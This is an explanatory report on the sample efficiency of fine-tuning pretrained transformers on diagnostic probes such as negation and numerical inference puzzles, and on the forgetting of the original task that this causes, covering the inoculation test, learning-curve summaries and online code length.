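# How many examples a pretrained transformer needs to learn a new behaviour, and what this does to its original task

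## The question and the concepts it needs

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, the hypothesis "Dave didn't visit Israel" contradicts the premise "Dave has only visited Israel". In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, then a leading language model from Google, on several thousand automatically generated pairs. These formed six sets of simple logic puzzles, including one built around negations like the example above. BERT labelled 91% of the test pairs correctly in SNLI, the Stanford benchmark for the task, but averaged 47% on the puzzles, where always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

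An obvious remedy is to keep training the model, this time on puzzles. How many puzzles does it need before it answers them reliably, and how much of the 91% does it lose in the process? Developers face the same two questions whenever they add a skill to an existing model, which they do continually with today's language models.

### What a failed test can mean

The 47% has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

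A model may lack the ability to take in the information a task depends on, and more examples won't fix that. For instance, Decomposable Attention, an older inference model, ignores word order, so "the actor paid the judge" and "the judge paid the actor" are the same input to it.

Or the model may have the ability but fail because of the format. The Dave puzzles are written in odd English. Some list one traveller after another before they get to the point, and the sentences in the negation set average about 21 words, compared with 12 in the benchmarks. A model could handle "only" and "didn't" well enough in ordinary prose and still make mistakes here.

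The remaining possibility is that the ability made almost no difference to the answers in the training data, so the model never learned to apply it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the clearest case. It considers the crude rule of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In the training portion of MultiNLI, a second large benchmark, 2,158 pairs fit the rule and only 261 break it. The rule therefore causes few errors in training, but a model that adopts it fails on test pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, as BERT did. Yet earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the grammatical information, but that MultiNLI contained little evidence of how to use it for inference.

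Further training on a few examples helps to tell these cases apart. If a hundred Dave puzzles bring the model close to a perfect score on new puzzles with new names, it is hard to argue that the network was incapable of the task. If thousands of puzzles change nothing, it looks much more likely that the network was incapable. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this reasoning into a test with three outcomes.

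The inference is limited, though, because a few puzzles show the model both the format and that negation matters, so we can't tell from a quick recovery which of the two it had been missing. The model can also recover quickly by learning a shortcut that works only on these puzzles, while still lacking the ability.

### The vocabulary

BERT is a transformer, a kind of neural network that processes a passage by weighing its words against one another. Its developers first trained it on a very large body of text to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence had followed another, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a further, usually much smaller, dataset. The BERT model tested on the Dave example had already been fine-tuned once, on the roughly 940,000 labelled sentence pairs of SNLI and MultiNLI, and training on the puzzles would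 be a second round.

The original task is whatever the model did well before the new training, and researchers test the model on it again afterwards. For BERT, it is inference as the two benchmarks measure it. Current language models rarely have a single original task, so *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) instead uses an average over nine categories, including coding, mathematics, general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests.

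A set of Dave puzzles is a probe, a diagnostic test set that shows whether a model has one particular behaviour. Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, stress that such a set should measure what a model already knows and teach it nothing new. "Probe" also commonly means a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict some property of the input, a method Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. In a recent example, *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses classifiers to predict which outside capabilities a user's request calls for, based on a language model's activations before it starts to answer. A similar classifier might detect in BERT's activations that Dave's sentence contains a negation. Belinkov warns that success would show only that the information is present, and BERT might still not use it when choosing a label. In this report,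 "probe" on its own will mean the diagnostic test set.

Zero-shot accuracy is accuracy on the probe before the model has trained on any examples of it, so BERT's average of 47% is a zero-shot figure. (People who work with chatbots often use "zero-shot" in a related but different sense, for a prompt that contains no worked examples.) Sample efficiency is how few new examples a model needs to reach a stated level of accuracy on the probe. The level must be stated because a model that reaches 70% with very few puzzles may need many more to reach 95%.

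Forgetting is the fall in performance on the original task caused by training on something new. Researchers often call it "catastrophic forgetting", and *CapTrack* (2026), a framework for measuring it in language models, cites work on the problem going back to 1989. The usual measure is the drop in average accuracy, which can hide losses on some items behind gains on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts item by item instead. For example, a model might label 910 of 1,000 benchmark pairs correctly, then, after training on Dave puzzles, get 60 of those wrong and 40 right that it used to miss. Its accuracy falls from 91% to 89%, but the 60 pairs it newly gets wrong make up 6% of the benchmark. Some of those 60 will be pairs it had previously guessed right by chance. Harmon and colleagues add that even a real drop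 need not mean the knowledge is gone, because the model may still hold it but no longer produce it when asked.

An artifact is an accidental regularity in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the intended ability. Inference benchmarks have many, and their origin is mundane. The organisers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate the label "contradiction", presumably because negating something is the quickest way to contradict it. The templates behind the Dave example give this shortcut nothing to work with:

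| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Dave has only visited Israel | Dave didn't visit Israel | contradiction |
| Dave has only visited Israel | Dave didn't visit Russia | entailment |
| Dave has only visited Israel | Bill didn't visit Israel | neutral |

A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "didn't" gets the top row right and the other two wrong. The pair that opened this section would therefore be a poor test by itself, because a model could pass it using only this rule.

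The last distinction is between elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already had, and teaching, which gives it one it lacked. If BERT can already work out what "only" implies, a few Dave puzzles just get it to apply this when it picks a label. If it can't, it also has to learn the logic from them. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can start from the same zero-shot accuracy, because a hidden ability and a missing one may produce the same wrong answers. Accuracy can also rise with more examples in both cases, so a rising score doesn't show whether the model is being elicited or taught.

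Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the boundary between elicitation and creation at what the model could practically produce before the training, with a realistic amount of sampling and search. This criterion suits models that write text but fits BERT awkwardly, because a model that chooses among three labels can always pick the correct one by luck. For BERT, what matters is whether it can pick the correct label consistently.

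### Two numbers, read together

Let $P(k)$ be a model's accuracy on the probe after training on $k$ new examples, and $O(k)$ its accuracy on the original task at the same moment. For a target probe score $s$, the two quantities of interest are

$$N(s) = \min\{k : P(k) \ge s\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = O(0) - O(N(s)).$$

$N(s)$ is the number of examples the model needs to reach the target. $C$ is the number of percentage points it has lost on the original task by that point. Richardson and Sabharwal call this kind of loss the inoculation cost, after the name Liu and colleagues gave their test.

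Two hypothetical models show why both are necessary. Each starts at 90% on the benchmark and 47% on the Dave puzzles, and the target is 90% on the puzzles.

| | New examples | Probe | Original task | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Model B | 100 | 50% | 90% | 0 |
| Model B | 2,000 | 90% | 88% | 2 |

Model A needs only a twentieth as many examples as model B, but after learning to solve the puzzles about Dave it mislabels three ordinary pairs in ten, up from one in ten. Model B loses no accuracy on its original task after 100 examples because it has learned almost nothing. Joshi and colleagues describe the extreme case: with the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) at zero, a model forgets nothing because it doesn't change. They chose new tasks with plenty of room for improvement, partly so that no method could appear to preserve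 old skills simply by failing to learn.

At the same probe score, A has lost 20 points on the original task and B has lost 2. Which is better depends on how hard the puzzles are to get and how much the original task still matters.

The two numbers depend on both the model and how it is trained. Joshi and colleagues show that the same model, trained on the same data with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples used for each adjustment), can make similar gains but forget very different amounts. Model A's 20 points might therefore be due to the model itself or to a careless choice of settings.

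### Where the question came from

Researchers began asking about these numbers after several diagnostic datasets exposed failures in the leading systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading comprehension test. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" when the passage ended with an irrelevant sentence about a player of that name.

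Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built inference pairs that were deliberately simpler than those in SNLI, and the best systems still did poorly. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added empty phrases such as "and false is not true" to ordinary hypotheses. This phrase doesn't change the correct label, but its "not" can mislead a model that has learned to associate negation with contradiction. *Beyond Leaderboards*, a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), found six papers of this general kind from 2014 to 2017, 17 from 2018 and 38 from 2019.

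In much of this work, researchers trained a model on a benchmark, tested it on the new set and reported the drop in performance. Schlegel and colleagues note that a test set with no training examples of its own can show what a model picked up from the benchmark, but not whether that type of model could acquire the ability at all. To find that out, researchers have to give it examples to learn from. McCoy and colleagues did this in 2019, adding 30,000 examples modelled on their own test to the MultiNLI training data and retraining their models. They listed how many such examples a model needs as an open question.

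Richardson and colleagues had a practical reason to keep that number small. Language contains many phenomena like Dave's "only", and retraining on more than 900,000 benchmark pairs each time someone discovered a new gap would have been too slow. They instead continued training on the new pairs alone, often for just a few minutes, and then checked how far the benchmark score had fallen.

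## Fine-tuning on a few probe examples to find out why a model fails

Liu and colleagues called their diagnostic test inoculation, treating the model as a patient and the probe examples as a small dose of a pathogen. (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a different technique with a similar name, which adds an instruction to the training data that deliberately calls up an unwanted trait, so that the model shows less of the trait once the instruction is gone.)

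### The procedure and its three outcomes

The test has five steps:

1. Train a model on the original data, then test it on both the original test set and the probe. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
2. Draw 1,000 probe examples at random for training, and take the smaller training sets from within them, so that the set of 5 lies inside the set of 100, and so on. A larger set then adds examples without replacing any.
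3. For each set, continue training the original model on those examples alone.
4. Stop when the score on the original task's development set (held-back examples for monitoring the training) has not improved for five epochs, or passes through the new examples.
5. Test the model on both test sets again.

The experimenters use performance on the original task to decide when to stop fine-tuning, even though the extra training is for the probe. Monitoring performance on the probe would require more probe examples, so a result reported for 100 examples would depend on more than 100. The rule also lets the experimenters check that the model has not completely forgotten its original task.

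In the notation of the previous section, the share of the gap that a model has closed after $k$ examples is

$$G(k) = \frac{P(k) - P(0)}{O(0) - P(0)}.$$

A model that starts at 75% on the benchmark and 55% on the probe has a gap of 20 points. It has closed 90% of that gap when it reaches 73% on the probe.

If the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the original training data, which probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a fundamental weakness. If the original score drops, regardless of the probe score, they infer that the new examples conflict with the old ones, for example because the labels occur in different proportions or one dataset contains an artifact that the other lacks. Results can also fall between these outcomes.

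They applied the test to five sets of inference pairs by Naik and colleagues and to Adversarial SQuAD, the reading test with the misleading sentence about Jeff Dean. SQuAD is a benchmark of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. They used Decomposable Attention and ESIM for inference, and BiDAF and QANet for reading. ESIM is built on a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time.

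| Probe | What is unusual about the examples | Gap after extra training | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | holds |
| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | holds |
| Spelling errors | one misspelled word in the hypothesis | hardly changes | holds |
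| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | hardly changes | holds |
| Numerical reasoning | statements about quantities | closes fully, with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (Decomposable Attention) | falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | a misleading last sentence in the passage | BiDAF closes about 60% with 400 examples | falls by about 7% |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, so ESIM was probably capable of handling "and true is true" all along. Length mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because ESIM scored only 2.5% below its benchmark score before fine-tuning, which left little room for improvement. Misspellings caused a larger gap, and a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter did no better. Liu and colleagues concluded that the problem went beyond how the model represents words.

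The losses reported for each training set are for the learning rate with the best probe score, out of several tried. Another learning rate might have scored almost as well on the probe while preserving more of the model's performance on the original task. This is the idea behind joint selection, covered in a later section.

None of the four models was a pretrained transformer. QANet uses self-attention, the core mechanism of transformers, but the network as a whole was not pretrained.

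### Learning the probe without learning the ability

The numerical result was the most suspicious. Naik and colleagues had tested six models on these pairs, and none beat the 33% expected from guessing. Yet ESIM closed the entire gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, which seems far too few to learn to reason about quantities.

The explanation lies in how Naik and colleagues generated the pairs. They might start from a sentence saying that Tim has 350 pounds of cement. To make an entailed hypothesis, they changed the number and put "less than" or "more than" in front of it: Tim has less than 750 pounds. To make a neutral pair, they swapped the two sentences, since knowing that Tim has less than 750 pounds doesn't settle whether he has 350. To make a contradiction, they either changed the number and added no phrase, or added a phrase and left the number alone. The position of the phrase therefore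 gives away most of the labels. Liu and colleagues counted how far three rules get on the full set of 7,596 pairs:

| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Answer | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | contradiction | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| In the sentence where a swapped pair has it | neutral | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Only in the other sentence | entailment | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All pairs | | 7,596 | 6,233 (82%) |

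A model that learns these rules gets 82% without comparing any numbers. The rules may also lower accuracy on MultiNLI, where, according to Naik and colleagues, crowd workers often used "more than" and "less than" to write contradictions. This could partly explain why the original scores fell. Liu and colleagues concluded more generally that when a model masters a probe quickly and loses accuracy on its original task, the probe is likely to cover only a narrow aspect of the ability it is named after.

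The problem is worst when one label dominates. Every pair in another of Naik and colleagues' sets, on antonyms, is a contradiction, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". A model can score 100% on this set by always answering "contradiction", but its benchmark score will then fall sharply. Liu and colleagues left this set out of their experiments and warned that their method needs reasonably balanced labels.

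Adversarial SQuAD also offers a shortcut, because the misleading sentence always comes last. In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) trained ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained transformer, on 700 examples. Its F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones) rose from 71.0 to 81.3 on the probe and fell from 86.3 to 84.2 on SQuAD. When they shuffled the sentences of each passage, so that the misleading one could be anywhere, the same training raised the probe score by only 4.9 points instead of 10.3, so about half of the improvement seems to have depended on the sentence's position. Both gains may be too high, since Chen and Tanrikulu don't describe keeping the training questions out of the test.

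Even when training on probe examples closes the gap without hurting the original task, this doesn't prove that the model failed only because its training data lacked such examples. Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to a copy of every MultiNLI training pair, and retrained a simple recurrent network on the copies and the originals together. Its accuracy on pairs with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary pairs. But the network had learned to disregard only that particular phrase, and it scored 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red".

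Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT on numerical sentence pairs that they built from templates. With enough training, it did well on new pairs from the same range of numbers. They then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Its accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. They suspected that BERT had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger. By the criteria of Liu and colleagues, BERT's success within the same range would have pointed to a gap in MultiNLI, but its failure on other ranges pointed to a weakness in the model.

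### Pretrained transformers and tables

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to RoBERTa-large, a transformer pretrained with a refined version of BERT's method. The task was inference with a Wikipedia fact table as the premise. For example, the table for the album *Breakfast in America* entails the hypothesis that it is a 46-minute pop album. For one probe, they edited hypotheses with changes such as 46 minutes to 56, which turns the entailment into a contradiction.

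When an edit flipped the correct label in this way, RoBERTa gave the right answer 51.5% of the time. Training on 100 edited examples raised this to 57.9%, and using 200 or 300 didn't raise it further. Accuracy on the original test fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. On edited versions of hypotheses from the model's own training data, accuracy rose much more, from 53.9% to 79.3%, so most of the improvement didn't carry over to new material.

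Gupta and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa relied on artifacts in the original data that no longer worked in the edited data, and vice versa. Another possible cause is that they made no edited examples with the label "neutral", because those would often have required changing the table too. On a sample of original pairs with the other two labels, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from neutral pairs, probably because training on a hundred examples with no neutral ones made the model give that answer too rarely. If so, this is a milder case of the skewed labels that Liu and colleagues warned about.

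But that can't be the full explanation. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues edited the tables, for example giving the album the 125-minute running time of a film. Training on 300 such examples raised accuracy on flipped labels from 44.0% to 52.1% but lowered the original test score to 67.3%. This time accuracy on the original entailment and contradiction pairs also dropped, from 72.0% to 65.6%.

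*Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up with the same kind of tables. It compared five kinds of edit, with 500 training examples of each. RoBERTa-large started at 72.7% on the original test.

| Kind of edit in training | Accuracy on that edit, before | After | Original test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46.9% | 71.9% | 66.9% |
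| Numbers | 67.2% | 85.4% | 62.1% |
| Places | 70.2% | 86.1% | 55.8% |
| Misspellings | 57.3% | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrases | 67.1% | 66.8% | 73.6% |

RoBERTa lost accuracy on the original test whenever it learned to handle a type of edit, and kept its accuracy only when it hardly learned the edit. What it learned also seems fairly general. After training on edited places, it scored 84.6% on edited numbers, almost the same as after training on edited numbers. It can't have learned much about numbers from place names, so perhaps it learned that a hypothesis with a changed detail is usually false.

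The losses were avoidable. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 500 examples of all five kinds mixed together, it still scored 72.6% on the original test and reached 66.1% on negation, 82.0% on numbers and 80.5% on places. A varied set of examples presumably makes the model less likely to rely on one crude rule.

### Whether "no change" proves a weakness

Fine-tuning on misspelled examples barely improved the accuracy of ESIM or RoBERTa on such examples. Liu and colleagues interpret this kind of result as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model. But accuracy can also stay flat because the training was too short or used poor settings.

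This happens easily with small datasets. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, 2020) trained the large version of BERT on 1,000 MultiNLI examples. It averaged 52.2% after the usual three epochs and 67.5% after longer training on the same examples. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, 2020) cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples each and trained BERT 25 times on each, varying only the random seed. With three epochs, many runs did no better than always giving the most common answer. When they trained for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run across all three datasets did this badly. The comparison with inoculation is imperfect, because BERT was learning a task from scratch in both studies, while inoculation starts from a model that already knows the task. But when Gupta, Bhat and colleagues used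 inoculation, RoBERTa's training didn't converge at two of the three learning rates they tried.

The stopping rule used by Liu and colleagues could have caused a similar problem. A model that has finished training on MultiNLI is unlikely to improve at it by training on misspellings, so training may end after about five epochs, or about 20 weight updates with 100 examples in batches of 32. But they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the same method worked within 100 examples on negation and word overlap. A simple training failure is therefore not the most likely explanation for the result on misspellings.

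The limit of 1,000 examples is a more serious concern. "And true is true" is the same in every example, while misspellings differ from one example to the next, so one would expect them to take more examples. In the experiments by Rozen and colleagues, BERT started at 39.8% on the numerical pairs and needed about 10,000 examples before it seemed to have learned them, with a loss of up to 6.5% on MultiNLI. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 could easily have diagnosed an incapable model. Even the 10,000 may partly reflect the settings, because their learning rate was nearly thirty times lower than the one Zhang and colleagues used. (A later section deals with how to summarise a whole learning curve.)

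Another way to check the diagnosis is to change the model and keep the original training data. If the older models fail on misspellings because of a weakness in the models, and on negation because of a gap in MultiNLI, then a better model trained on the same MultiNLI should improve mainly on misspellings. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) fine-tuned pretrained transformers on MultiNLI, without any probe examples, and compared them with older recurrent networks.

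| Model | MultiNLI | Spelling errors | Length mismatch | Word overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked recurrent network | 74.2% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 85.3% | 87.5% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

RoBERTa's gaps fit the diagnosis well. They are under 5 points on misspellings and 2.5 on length mismatch, but about 26 on word overlap and 31 on negation, where its training data was no better than the older models'.

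"Weakness of the model" should be read narrowly, because not all recurrent networks share the weakness. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, a simpler recurrent network lost only about 5 points on misspellings. They suggest that it did well because it averages over all the words in a sentence, which dilutes the effect of a single misspelled word. The transformers' success may also come from their pretraining data rather than their design. Aspillaga and colleagues think that the huge body of pretraining text may have contained plenty of natural typing errors. If so, the older models failed partly for lack of data, in far larger amounts than the 1,000 examples of an inoculation test.

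## Measuring sample efficiency from a learning curve

A learning curve plots accuracy on the probe against the number of new training examples, from zero-shot accuracy at the left to accuracy with the largest training set at the right. It makes researchers less likely to dismiss a model after too few examples, as they could have done with BERT on the numerical pairs.

### Making the curve

Researchers usually space the training set sizes by a roughly constant factor, such as 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000. Going from 100 examples to 200 tends to change a model much more than going from 3,000 to 3,100, so with equal steps most of the computing time would go to the flat part of the curve.

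A drawback of nested training sets, like those in the inoculation test, is that if the first 100 examples happen to be unusually helpful, every larger set benefits too. The remedy is to draw several chains of nested sets and repeat the whole curve for each, with a new random seed. The seed also determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new layers.

Researchers usually average the scores from several runs, which can mislead when some runs fail outright. If four runs reach 90% and a fifth gets stuck at 40%, the mean is 80%, which is not close to any run's score. Plotting the runs individually shows the failed one.

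It is better to tune the learning rate and the number of updates separately for each training set size. With three epochs and batches of 32, a model gets about 12 weight updates from 100 examples and about 280 from 3,000. A poor score at a small size may therefore reflect too little training rather than too few examples, as it did for BERT in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Tuning also uses up examples. If a researcher trains a model on 100 examples and uses another 500 held-back probe examples to pick the best of ten learning rates, the point labelled "100" on the curve actually used 600. Choosing the learning rate on the final test set is worse, because it inflates the score. A reasonable compromise is to use the same held-back examples for all the models and report how many there were.

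### Three ways to summarise it

Suppose two models produce these curves:

| New examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 30% |
| 300 | 80% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 92% |

One summary is the number of examples needed to reach a threshold, which the first section called $N(s)$. At a threshold of 85%, the models tie at 1,000 examples. The tie is partly due to the gaps between the tested sizes. A went from 80% to 88% between 300 and 1,000 examples, and a straight line between those points (with the sizes on a logarithmic scale) crosses 85% at about 640. The result also depends on the threshold. A reaches 80% with 300 examples and B with 1,000, but B reaches 91% with 3,000 and A never does.

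Another summary is the curve's maximum accuracy, which is 92% for B and 90% for A. This is a fair estimate of how well each model can do with the data available, but it depends on where the experiment ends. If the experiment had stopped at 1,000 examples, A would have had the higher maximum, 88% to 85%.

The third is an average that gives more weight to the small sizes. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, call it WS and use weights that decrease linearly. With weights $w_j$ for the sizes $k_j$,

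$$\text{WS} = \frac{\sum_j w_j P(k_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, model A averages (240 + 240 + 176 + 90) / 10 = 74.6 and model B averages (120 + 180 + 170 + 92) / 10 = 56.2. The weights favour small training sets because performance there depends more on pretraining than on the new examples.

The average depends heavily on how the sizes are weighted. In the ordinary area under the curve, with sizes on a linear scale, the stretch from 1,000 to 3,000 examples makes up more than two thirds of the width, and the two models are almost level there. A then averages 86.5 and B 81.6, so A's lead shrinks from 18 points to 5. No single number can show that A is the better choice for someone who can collect only a hundred examples and B for someone with 3,000.

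### How much of the curve is due to pretraining

A model's learning curve may rise quickly because pretraining prepared it for the task, or because the task is easy to learn from examples. Talmor and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these explanations. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa on eight tasks, and their main example is comparing ages. The input is "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age", followed by the speaker's own age, and the model fills the blank with "younger" or "older". Pretraining had taught these models to fill in blanks, so they could attempt this without further training.

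Each curve covers seven training-set sizes, roughly doubling from 62 examples to 4,000, and each point averages several seeds. The age task trains on numbers from 43 to 120 and tests on numbers from 15 to 38, so a model can't succeed by memorising pairs of numbers. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Zero-shot | WS | Maximum | WS, last layer only | Points lost without language | Points lost with key words replaced |
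|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98% | 98 | 100% | 97 | 51 | 31 |
| BERT, whole-word masking | 70% | 82 | 100% | 69 | 15 | 13 |
| BERT-large | 50% | 52 | 57% | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline without a pretrained transformer | 49% | 58 | 79% | not tested | 0 | 0 |

RoBERTa-large needs no examples. The second model is a version of BERT that was trained to fill in whole missing words, whereas the original often had to fill in only parts of words. It reaches the same maximum score as RoBERTa-large, and only the zero-shot score and WS show that it started from a much lower score. BERT-large never does much better than guessing.

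The last three columns and the bottom row are the controls. In the first control, Talmor and colleagues remove nearly all the language. The sentence shrinks to "24 ___ 55", and the possible answers become "blah" for "older" and "ya" for "younger". A model can still learn from examples which nonsense word goes with which order of the numbers, but its knowledge of English no longer helps. If the curve stays the same, the model wasn't making much use of the language. The table gives the average distance between the two curves, weighted as in WS. RoBERTa-large drops to guessing. The whole-word version of BERT loses only 15 points, which suggests that it learned part of the task from the new examples. BERT-large loses nothing because it was already guessing.

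The second control replaces only the most important words in the sentence, here "age" and "than", with nonsense such as "da" and "blah". This is a milder test because the model can use the rest of the sentence, but RoBERTa-large still loses 31 points.

Another control restricts training in the small two-layer network that turns the transformer's output into an answer. Normally both layers are trained, but here only the last one is, so success means that the answer was already easy to extract. RoBERTa-large's score barely changes under this restriction, while the score of the whole-word version of BERT falls from 82 to 69.

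For the baseline, the same small network receives plain word vectors in place of the transformer's output. These vectors do come from a large body of text, but each word has the same vector in every sentence. The baseline reaches 79%, far above BERT-large. A transformer that climbed to 79% on this task would therefore have given no evidence that its pretraining helped. (Where a pretrained model does learn faster than one without pretraining, the horizontal distance between their curves is the number of examples saved, an idea that returns later under the name "effective data transferred".)

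The baseline makes the biggest difference on a task about frequency, where the model chooses among "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always" in sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns". RoBERTa-large's rise from 14% to 55% would look like rapid learning without the baseline, which rises from 20% to 56%. On four of the eight tasks, every pretrained model did poorly compared with the controls.

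Even a perfect curve supports only a narrow conclusion. Talmor and colleagues rewrote the age sentence in terms of birth years, and RoBERTa-large still got 76% right without training, correctly treating someone born in 1980 as older than someone born in 2000. When they replaced the years with typical ages and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, its accuracy was only 12%, apparently because it relied on the size of the numbers regardless of the wording. For each task, they had also tried several wordings and kept the one with the best average zero-shot score. This is fair to the models, but the zero-shot score then describes a model's performance on a well-chosen sentence.

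### What frozen representations leave out

In the age experiment, Talmor and colleagues kept the transformer fixed and trained only the small network on top. Their curve therefore measures how easily that network can extract the answer from what the transformer already computes. It doesn't measure how many examples a model needs when fine-tuning can change all of its weights, and BERT-large might do much better than 57% in that case.

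oLMpics did train the whole network on two tasks whose answers were too varied for a fill-in-the-blank format. One asks for an object with two properties, such as "What is usually located at hand and used for writing?" (a pen). RoBERTa-large reached 87% and the baseline 49%, but their WS scores were 49 and 39, so most of the advantage appeared only at the larger training sizes. Part of the slow start comes from the layer that scores the answers, which begins with random values. RoBERTa-large also lost an average of only 4 points when most of the language was removed from the input, which makes it hard to tell how much of its final 87% came from pretraining.

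Freezing also makes it impossible to measure forgetting. Restoring a saved copy of the original output layers recovers the original model exactly, so inoculation causes no loss of performance on the original task, whatever the probe results.

### From accuracy to bits

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct label of a Dave puzzle a probability of 10% before training, 30% after 100 examples and 60% after 300. With three possible labels, 30% can't be the highest probability, so the model gets this puzzle wrong at the first two measurements, even though the probability of the correct label triples between them.

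The loss captures this improvement. For one example it is

$$\ell = -\log_2 p(\text{correct label}),$$

measured in bits. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 25% gives 2 bits and certainty gives 0. In the Dave example, the loss falls from 3.3 bits to 1.7 and then to 0.7.

The bits measure the length of a message that conveys the training labels. Donoway and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions, which uses fewer bits for more likely labels. The number of bits she sends equals the model's loss on that example. Both then train their copies on that example, so the copies remain identical, and Alice sends the next label using the updated predictions. By the end,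 Bob has all the labels and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

The total cost is the online code length, also called prequential code length. If $\theta_i$ stands for the model's weights after $i$ examples, it is

$$\text{MDL}(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The abbreviation stands for minimum description length. A model that learns quickly soon makes the remaining labels cheap to send. (This is the length of a message containing labels. It is different from program length, which a later section uses to describe how complex a task is.)

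### Slices and areas

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show how several measures fit on one graph. Let $L(i)$ be the average loss on new examples after training on $i$ of them. Plotting $L(i)$ against $i$ gives a learning curve that goes down instead of up. Let $\varepsilon$ be a loss low enough for the task to count as learned.

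| Measure | Formula | On the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at a fixed size | $L(n)$ | height of the curve at $n$ |
| Online code length | $\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} L(i)$ | area under the curve up to $n$ |
| Epsilon sample complexity | $\min\{n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\}$ | where the curve first reaches a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$ |
| Surplus description length | $\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \max(0, L(i) - \varepsilon)$ | area between the curve and that line |

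Here the code length is an average over possible datasets. The sums start at 0 because Alice sends the first label before any training.

If a model's loss is 2 bits before training, 1 bit after one example and 0.5 bits after two or more, sending five labels takes 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4.5 bits. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the sample complexity is two examples and the surplus description length is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits.

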